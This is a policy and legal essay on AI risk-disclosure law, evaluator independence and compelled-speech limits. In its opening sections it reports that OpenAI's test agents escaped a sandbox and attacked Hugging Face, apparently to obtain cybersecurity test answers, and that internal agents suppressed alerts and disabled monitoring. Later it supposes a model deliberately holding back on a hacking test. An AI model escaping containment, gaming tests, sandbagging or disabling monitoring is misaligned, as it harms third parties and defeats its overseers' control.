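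### The attack that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

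California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and there is evidence that catastrophic risk has materially increased. While drafting the law, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to include only those that caused harm.

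The attack would have been a useful warning because nobody was hurt. A few weeks later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

Other states also demanded answers. A coalition of 15 wrote to OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) accuses the company of failing to confirm that its "secure and isolated testing environment" was either secure or isolated.

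### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on November 16, about four months after the attack, whereas the SEC took years to act after the disasters at Vale, BP and Boeing.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how it tested experimental models. Bonta says that the company gave assurances of strict control, constant oversight, robust monitoring and sandboxes (isolated test environments) strong enough to contain the models. He offers several kinds of evidence against them:

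- The agents escaped and attacked another company.
- OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out.
- It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
- It broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

Most of these allegations concern past events that should have left logs, but the exact wording of each assurance will also matter. "Our sandbox prevents models from reaching the internet" is a statement of fact that one escape could disprove, while "We take strong precautions" is closer to puffery.

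OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, as Xinhua describes it, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Leaving out at least 53 others would be misleading if OpenAI presented the 27 as a full count, but might not be if it presented them as examples. A raw incident count is also hard to interpret without the number of tests.

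The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. It does not cite SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state base a claim on a violation of another statute.

The older law has several advantages for Bonta. California courts generally require the state to prove only that a company's statements were likely to mislead the public, not that the company meant to deceive anyone. In this respect the law is closer to Section 11 than SB 53 is. The statements do not have to concern a risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. A court can also order a company to change its practices, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines.

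The Unfair Competition Law's maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the maximum total would be only $400,000. But courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court approved penalties of about $302 million on that basis against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalties were imposed under this law and a related advertising law.

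OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that since the attack, OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone, 2026). Sandbox escapes at other labs would not make an assurance about OpenAI's own sandbox true, but they might support an argument that the public already knew sandboxes could fail.

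Bonta also cites as evidence OpenAI's later report, in October, that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Developers may conclude that publishing such findings is risky. But silence did not protect OpenAI either, since Bonta also accuses it of refusing to give investigators detailed information about every incident.

### Other suits and investigations

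In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Boone counts at least eight state lawsuits over harm from the chatbot. They mostly concern injuries to users from causes such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. These injuries are easier to document than the risk of a future catastrophe.

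Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies on November 12 to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies heavily on the companies' statements about AI risk, but the groups argue that those warnings are true. They quote the warning about insurance from Anthropic's registration statement, which the company had amended two days before the suit.

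Anthropic had told investors that its statements about risk could be used against it in court, and a suit used them that way before its shares began trading. The suit may still fail early. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm lies in the future. The attorney general does not have to show such a loss.

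The Federal Trade Commission is using similar powers at the national level. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. A subpoena is only a demand for information, so it does not show that either company misled anyone.

### What no court has decided

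No court has ruled on an alleged violation of SB 53 in the eleven months since it took effect. This is weak evidence about whether developers have been honest, because the incident reports are confidential and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating the Midas Project's first accusation.

So far, the accusations mostly concern promises, missing information and past events, which people can check against documents. Nobody has publicly tested the ban against a developer's opinion about catastrophic risk. A court would have to decide what makes such an opinion reasonable when experts disagree, and whether a developer must run an expensive experiment before giving one.

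Courts have also not yet decided whose interpretation of an ambiguous framework counts. If they defer to the developer's, developers will benefit from writing vaguely. If they use an ordinary reader's, a developer may have to keep commitments it did not mean to make.

The size of the fines depends on how courts count violations. They might treat a false sentence in a system card as one violation, or count another each time the developer repeats it in an interview. At $1 million per violation, 40 repetitions would add $40 million in fines, more than a careful review would cost.

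## Auditors, underwriters and outside evaluators

Lawsuits usually come too late to stop a false filing, but the due diligence defence in Section 11 gives underwriters, directors and named experts a reason to check filings beforehand. These people are gatekeepers, because a company usually can't sell its securities to the public without them. An AI disclosure law could rely on gatekeepers too, but many of the people best qualified to check claims about AI risk work for small nonprofits that couldn't pay large damages if they were wrong.

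### How hard a gatekeeper has to look

BarChris Construction, which built bowling alleys, sold $3.5 million of convertible bonds in May 1961 and filed for bankruptcy seventeen months later. Its prospectus had reported $6.9 million in unfilled orders, but the true figure was about $2.4 million. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal judge in New York considered each defendant separately and found that none had proved diligence for the whole prospectus.

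The underwriters' lawyers had questioned BarChris's managers and accepted their answers without reading the main contracts, which would have exposed the error in the orders. The judge held that underwriters must do more than accurately repeat what a company tells them. An outside director who had joined the board a month before the sale could trust the accountants' figures but was liable for errors elsewhere. The accounting firm had assigned the review of changes since the last audit to a man of about thirty who wasn't yet a certified public accountant and had never worked on a bowling company. He spent twenty and a half hours on it and verified none of the answers he got.

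*In re WorldCom* (2004) limited how far underwriters can rely on auditors. WorldCom, a telephone company, sold about $17 billion of bonds in 2000 and 2001 and collapsed in 2002 after admitting it had hidden billions of dollars of costs. The banks that underwrote the bonds argued that they could rely on the annual accounts because Arthur Andersen had audited them. Judge Denise Cote refused to rule for the banks without a trial. She held that an underwriter can't rely on audited accounts if it has seen a red flag that would make a careful person doubt them.

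WorldCom reported spending about 43% of its revenue on carrying calls over other companies' lines, compared with about 47% at AT&T and 53% at Sprint. A jury could have found that figure too good to be true. The banks settled for about $6 billion, and former outside directors paid nearly $25 million of their own money.

Suppose an outside evaluator certifies that an AI model scored 20% on a hacking test, while similar models from rivals scored 60%. Under the reasoning in *WorldCom*, the developer's directors couldn't rely on the certification alone. They would have to ask whether someone had cut the test short or the model had held back.

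### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Liability didn't stop Arthur Andersen from approving false accounts at WorldCom or at the energy company Enron. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other work, so an auditor who upset Enron's managers risked losing a large client. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen soon stopped auditing public companies.

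Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A public company's chief executive and chief financial officer must now personally certify its annual and quarterly reports. Auditors can no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. At larger companies, they must also audit internal controls, the procedures a company uses to catch its own errors. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the biggest audit firms every year and most others at least every three years.

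In 2023, the board's inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed, meaning that the auditor had signed without enough evidence. The rate fell to 39% in 2024, and from 26% to 20% at the four largest US firms. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong.

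Inspections seem to improve audits. Some countries refused to let the board inspect their auditors. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors the board could inspect were more likely than those it could not to report weak controls and to warn that a client might fail.

An audit of internal controls may be the most useful of these ideas for AI. An auditor can't rerun every dangerous-capability test, but can check whether the developer has a system that records every test and stops staff from deleting bad results.

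### The week in July 2010 when nobody would sign

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave their top rating to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed. The agencies faced little risk of liability under Section 11, because an SEC rule from the early 1980s exempted their ratings from expert liability. Under the rule, a company could print a rating in its prospectus without the agency's consent.

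The Dodd-Frank Act, signed on July 21, 2010, abolished that exemption. A company that wanted to include a rating in its registration statement needed the rating agency's written consent, and an agency that consented would be liable as an expert. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch all refused. They argued that a rating is an opinion about the future, so they couldn't accept liability for it as though it were an audited figure.

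Ordinary corporate borrowers could leave ratings out of their prospectuses. But SEC rules required sellers of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from people's payments on car loans, credit cards or similar debts, to disclose a rating in the prospectus if the sale depended on one, as it usually did. Sellers needed the rating agencies' consent to do this, and the agencies refused. New public sales stalled, and Ford's lending arm put off a bond sale.

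Congress had tried to make the rating agencies more accountable, but within two days the government had given up on enforcing the requirement. On July 22, SEC staff told Ford's lending arm that they wouldn't recommend enforcement action if it left the ratings out. Other sellers could rely on the same letter, and the market reopened. The relief was due to last six months, but in November the staff extended it indefinitely. Investors still got ratings, but outside the registration statement, where Section 11 doesn't apply.

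In 2014, the SEC introduced a partial substitute. The chief executive of an entity that issues asset-backed securities must personally certify the disclosure before the entity can use the quick registration process. Refusing is harder for the executive than for a rating agency, because the company wants to sell the securities.

### What a liable AI evaluator would risk

If a law required a named expert to certify that a frontier model posed a low catastrophic risk before its developer could release it, evaluators would have even stronger reasons to refuse than the rating agencies had. The agencies were large, profitable companies with decades of records showing which borrowers had defaulted. METR lists about 25 technical staff besides its leaders, is funded by donations, and has no record of past AI catastrophes to check its judgment against.

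If every evaluator refused, the law would halt all new releases until the government backed down. Someone who wants a pause in AI development might welcome that, but legislators who wanted a pause could vote for one directly.

Suppose an evaluator charges $2 million for an opinion that has a 1% chance of being wrong, and an error would cost $1 billion in damages. The expected liability is $10 million, five times the fee. Insurance could spread the risk, but nobody knows how often such opinions are wrong, which an insurer would need to know.

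A cap on liability would make the work affordable. If the evaluator owed at most $20 million, its expected liability would fall to $200,000. But it would also have less reason to be careful, because halving the chance of error would save it $100,000 in expected damages, compared with $5 million without the cap. Legislators couldn't set the cap as a multiple of the fee, because METR doesn't charge one.

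Adapting the 1933 Act to AI would also be difficult because a model release has no underwriter. The nearest equivalents are cloud companies that resell access to models, such as Amazon. They have the money to pay damages and the engineers to investigate. However, Amazon owns part of Anthropic, so it would be investigating a company in which it has a financial stake.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

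Outside evaluators have only recently gained the right to publish much. METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, but in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* it asked people not to regard that work as an audit, because confidentiality agreements left it no right to share its findings with anyone else. METR (2026) disclosed that, as late as June 2026, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

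In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees what it calls employee-like access, with company equipment and desks in its offices. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

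A METR report from the following month gives an idea of how much redactions can hide. METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and conducting about fifteen interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

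*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists what METR could and couldn't discuss. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers have to take METR's word for the conclusions.

METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. It judged that the company's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version. METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the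 company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organizations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyzes what happens inside models. In September, Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access." In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say the program falls far short of that promise because evaluators can't read the company's internal messages and only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

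The most detailed public terms for an outside evaluation are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff get six weeks inside OpenAI, starting in early December, to review tests for deception and similar behavior. OpenAI must approve each person, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and no outsiders besides Transluce will see them unless the committee shares them.

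Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

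Financial auditors also collect written statements from managers. If managers refuse to sign them, the auditor normally can't give a clean opinion, and the company can't file proper accounts. But if OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo omits the relevant sentence from its report and adds one explaining the omission.

### How this compares with a financial audit

| | Auditor of a public company | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
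|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Fee from the company | None, but free use of models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| If the company ends the work | It must hire another auditor and report the change | It can continue without one | The pilot lasts only six weeks anyway |
| Standards | Detailed rules for accounts and audits | METR's own methods | A standard for working conditions, with no pass mark for safety |
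| Access | Whatever the auditor needs to support the opinion | Employee-like | Selected models, tests and records |
| Company's control over the report | Can't edit the opinion | Can require some redactions | Can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Liability to investors under Section 11 | Yes, for audited accounts in a registration statement | None, unless it agrees to be named as an expert | None, unless it agrees to be named as an expert |

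METR is more independent than an accounting firm in one respect, because it takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But METR needs access to do this work, and developers can withdraw it.

Four companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR says its need for good relationships with companies influenced the design and made it slower to challenge redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

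Personal ties are another concern. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that many METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants, and that METR is too small and powerless to check Anthropic. The point about power is stronger. AI safety is a small field, so a rule against friendships could exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. Congress could, however, give evaluators legal rights of access without waiting for the field to grow.

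Goodfire's position is more awkward. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly declined. Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it looks more like consulting than auditing, and Sarbanes-Oxley was right to separate the two.

Standards are at an early stage. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* cites an AEF-1 provision that requires evaluators to publish a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles, under which a company gets time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. Neither document specifies how much risk is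 acceptable.

### Proposals for AI audits

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues set out the fullest plan in January 2026, proposing four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they would verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that work even if it is trying to deceive them. The group recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It considers the top two infeasible for now.

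Stating the level of assurance would help readers and courts. Accountants already distinguish an audit from a review, which involves much less checking. The banks that underwrote WorldCom's bonds faced liability partly because they treated Andersen's review of quarterly figures like an audit.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the British research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. This would go far beyond a six-week pilot. The assessments would cover how a developer monitors its AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned.

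OpenAI proposed compulsory annual audits in June 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that these would test whether a developer followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions justified. Khan suggests filing an unredacted version with a regulator and appointing someone to settle disputes over redactions. These measures would have helped with METR's report on Anthropic. She also notes that with roughly five frontier labs to examine, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

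*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes reversing the incentives in Section 11. Government-authorized private bodies would certify developers who opted in, and those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. These bodies would compete, so they could try different standards and adapt faster than an agency. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they would have to be strong. Borrowers could choose among competing rating agencies, and a developer would likewise have an incentive to choose the most lenient certifier. The people at the concert would lose a claim against the developer without gaining one against the certifier.

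The FRONTIER Act would license outside assessors and require audits, but none of these plans would make careless experts compensate the people who relied on their opinions, as Section 11 does.

### What an auditor could certify

An auditor with full access could already certify statements it can verify from company records, such as which version the developer tested, what it scored and how many incidents occurred. The auditor could also certify that the developer carried out each step its framework required before release.

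Accountants have a suitable format for this, the agreed-upon procedures report, in which they perform a fixed list of checks and report the results without giving an overall opinion. An evaluator could accept liability for such a report because careful work would nearly always make it accurate. The rating agencies might have signed too if Congress had asked them only to certify that they had followed their published methods.

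An auditor can easily check the tests in a developer's filing, but certifying that the filing includes every relevant test is harder, because the auditor might never hear of one that was left out. Records of computing use would help, since large tests use a lot of processing time, but a short test by one engineer could escape notice. The auditor could still say that the developer's recording system was sound and that a search had found no undisclosed tests.

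Nobody could certify that a model's catastrophic risk is low. An informed outsider's opinion, like METR's on Anthropic's July models, is still useful. But after a disaster, a court would have no way to tell whether a careful opinion had underestimated the risk or had correctly judged the disaster unlikely.

Financial auditors face a milder version of this problem, because they can study thousands of earlier bankruptcies. They must say whether they have substantial doubt that a company can survive the next year, yet many companies go bankrupt without such a warning.

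A law could ask an AI evaluator only to state whether it had seen evidence that contradicted the developer's opinion about risk, and to describe any it had found. Accountants often give underwriters a similar statement when a company sells securities, writing that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that certain unaudited figures are wrong. The evaluator would be liable for hiding a contrary test result, but not for failing to predict an attack.

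## Constitutional limits and federal preemption

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and it protects companies too. A law requiring AI developers to publish their test scores would probably survive a free-speech challenge, but one requiring them to give an opinion on catastrophic risk might not. In November 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against a California law that required companies to give a similar kind of opinion about climate change.

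### How courts judge a disclosure rule

Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require an advertiser to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised that clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, would owe no legal fees if they lost, but he didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission.

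Courts apply a stricter test, intermediate scrutiny, to commercial speech that falls outside *Zauderer*. The government must show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. For noncommercial speech, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail it.

In 2018, the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California law that required licensed pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court reasoned that the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centers' own, and that abortion was not an "uncontroversial" subject. It added that it wasn't questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

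### Why securities filings have mostly escaped

A prospectus is compelled speech, but the Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether the disclosure rules in the Securities Act of 1933 satisfy the First Amendment. In a 1978 case about lawyers soliciting clients, the Court cited the exchange of information about securities as an example of speech that governments regulate without violating the Constitution. The usual justification for the disclosure rules is that the information concerns a particular sale, in which the seller knows far more than the buyer.

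That tolerance covers some opinions and forecasts, since risk factors are partly predictions. But a compelled statement isn't constitutional just because Congress requires it in a securities filing. The Dodd-Frank Act made companies investigate whether certain minerals in their products had financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If a company couldn't rule this out, it had to report that the product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

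In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down that required phrase by two votes to one. The majority held that *Zauderer* covers only advertising and product labels. It also thought the phrase made companies confess moral responsibility for a war, and that the government hadn't shown the phrase would help. Companies still had to file reports on their minerals.

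An AI risk filing aimed at investors could therefore rely on the securities tradition more easily than one aimed at the public. A law that adopted impact materiality would probably have to be defended without that tradition.

### Content moderation reports

California's next attempt to compel disclosure was a 2022 law requiring large social media platforms to report to the attorney general whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The state argued that it was only asking companies to describe their existing policies.

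In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California's requirements for social media companies to explain what they count as content such as hate speech probably violated the First Amendment. The court applied strict scrutiny because a company that explains this takes a position on a disputed subject. California agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce the provisions.

The same court had ruled weeks earlier on a law that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and give the assessments to the attorney general on request. The court held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional, even though the state would keep the assessments confidential. An AI law therefore couldn't avoid the compelled-speech problem simply by keeping its filings secret.

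### The climate ruling of November 2026

The Ninth Circuit's latest ruling, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, is the closest to AI risk. Decided on November 9, it concerned two California laws. SB 253 requires companies to report greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to report the financial risks they face from climate change. SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

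A divided Ninth Circuit panel allowed California to require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority considered these figures commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations and "function like product warnings in capital markets". The rule passed intermediate scrutiny, partly because studies had found that such reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

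The court ruled the other way on emissions from suppliers, customers and other outsiders. A company would have to collect those figures from others or estimate them from industry averages, and the court thought their connection to investment decisions was too remote.

SB 261 failed altogether. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected that companies would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and reputational damage, and judge how climate change should affect their strategies. It applied strict scrutiny and found that California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary reports or regulating emissions directly.

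The preliminary ruling decides only whether California can enforce the laws while the case continues, and the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could still review it. The trial court must decide whether the rest of SB 253 can remain in force without the rule on outsiders' emissions. If it can't, California may lose the power to require even the factual reports.

### xAI's challenge

Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their generative AI systems. The law lists twelve topics for the summary to cover, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech and destroys trade secrets.

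On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request to block California's AI training data transparency law (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). He criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). But he also found a "distinct possibility" that the company would eventually win under intermediate scrutiny, because consumers' curiosity alone is generally too weak a reason to compel speech (extract published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

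xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the decision on November 18. The court had published no ruling by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

xAI wants courts to limit *Zauderer* to preventing deception in advertising or to speech that proposes a sale. If they agreed, the effects would reach well beyond training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, warns that this would call into question California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and many ordinary health, safety and financial disclosures. Sokhansanj thinks that xAI faces significant hurdles, and notes that the Supreme Court recently declined to revisit the doctrine in a case about graphic cigarette warnings.

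### How an AI risk filing would fare

The Ninth Circuit's decisions bind federal trial courts in California, where several of the largest developers are based. If the climate ruling stands, the parts of an AI risk filing would probably fare differently:

| Required statement | Closest precedent | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| The version tested, its scores and the developer's own incidents | A company's own emissions | Good |
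| Harm caused by other companies' products that use the model | Suppliers' and customers' emissions | Poor, unless limited to what the developer already knows |
| The yearly chance that the model contributes to a catastrophe | SB 261's climate-risk reports | Doubtful |
| Why the remaining risk is acceptable | SB 261 and *X Corp.* | Poor |

The last row has a real example. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require developers to explain why any remaining risks "are appropriately managed", as quoted by Khan. OpenAI may be happy to give that explanation, but a competitor could refuse and sue.

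Investigators can't check a company's opinion on catastrophic risk, and a court may not let the government require one. Yet people outside the company would want that opinion more than any other statement, because they can't tell from a test score alone how likely an attack is.

California would also have less evidence for an AI law than it had for emissions reporting. No study shows that publishing AI test results prevents harm.

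### Arguments for requiring opinions anyway

A developer's risk assessment concerns its own product, whereas the disclosures under SB 261 concerned legislation, lawsuits and a changing climate. Drug makers already have to explain to regulators why their products are safe enough to sell. A court could treat AI risk assessments the same way, especially if the law required developers to answer a narrow technical question, such as whether the model helps novices make a particular class of weapon. This argument is good for narrow questions but weaker for an overall estimate of catastrophic risk, on which experts disagree and which has become a political issue.

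A legislature could also require developers to report only the assessments they have already made. "Our biosecurity team concluded in May that the risk was low" is a factual statement about what the team did, even though the team's conclusion is an opinion. SB 53 takes roughly this approach. But California made a similar argument in *X Corp.* and lost, although that case concerned the moderation of other people's speech.

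A disclosure law might also survive strict scrutiny, because preventing mass deaths is a stronger interest than informing investors about emissions. But the state would have to explain why it couldn't use an alternative that restricted speech less, and the court in the climate case mentioned direct regulation as one. Under that reasoning, a state could order developers to install safeguards with less legal risk than it could ask them whether safeguards were necessary. Supporters of securities-style disclosure generally prefer disclosure to mandated safeguards because it spares the government from deciding what is safe.

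A state can punish a false advertisement even if it couldn't have required the company to advertise, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court applied this principle to Nike's public statements about working conditions at its suppliers' factories. It treated the statements as commercial speech because Nike was describing its own business to potential customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it without deciding the issue.

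California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would be fairly secure against constitutional challenge when applied to a system card's claims about what a model can do. It would be harder to apply to a chief executive's essay about whether AI will destroy humanity, which looks more like a contribution to public debate. If a court struck down the duty to give an opinion, the ban could survive, but developers could avoid it by saying nothing.

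### Trade secrets and dangerous details

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and trade secrets can count as property. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned data that a pesticide maker had given to federal regulators. The Supreme Court held that the company's rights depended on the law in force when it submitted the data. A company could have a claim if the government broke a promise of confidentiality, but not if the company knew when it submitted the data that the government might publish them.

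A disclosure law that covers only future models is safer from constitutional challenge than one that also covers models already released. AB 2013 applies to models released since January 2022, more than two years before California passed it, which Sokhansanj thinks could help xAI challenge the law. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have already published general summaries under the law, so xAI may struggle to show that compliance would reveal anything valuable.

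SB 53 reduces the problem by letting developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Securities law similarly lets a company black out terms it keeps confidential in contracts attached to a filing, but only if they aren't material. An AI law couldn't copy that condition, because the most important finding might also be the most dangerous to publish. If a model explained how to make a virus spread more easily, the public would need to know that it could, but nobody should publish the explanation.

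The law could require developers to disclose their findings publicly and their methods only to the regulator. For example, a developer might publish that its model correctly answered 41 of 50 questions about enhancing viruses, along with human experts' score, and give the questions and answers only to the regulator. It would be liable for both the public and confidential versions. Otherwise, it could redact the model's score from the public version and leave only a reassuring paragraph about its safeguards.

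Confidential filing has its own drawbacks. Customers and investors can't rely on a document they have never seen, so they would have little basis for suing over it. An engineer who knew a statement was false might never learn the company had made it. The agency would also hold descriptions of every developer's most dangerous test results in one place, making it a target for hackers and foreign spies.

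### Federal preemption in December 2026

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can displace state rules altogether. Congress does not appear to have displaced state AI disclosure laws as of early December 2026. In November, California was still defending AB 2013 in court and suing OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law.

Opponents of state AI laws have tried to block them through Congress and the executive branch. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and asked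 the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so its effect depends on judges, agencies and Congress.

In its June 2026 proposal, OpenAI recommended that Congress adopt the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then preempt the states. Khan warns of a period in which neither system would work properly. Congress could preempt the state laws on the day a bill took effect, but the federal government would need years to develop the evaluation methods and recruit the assessors that the plan depends on.

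### What preemption would do to liability

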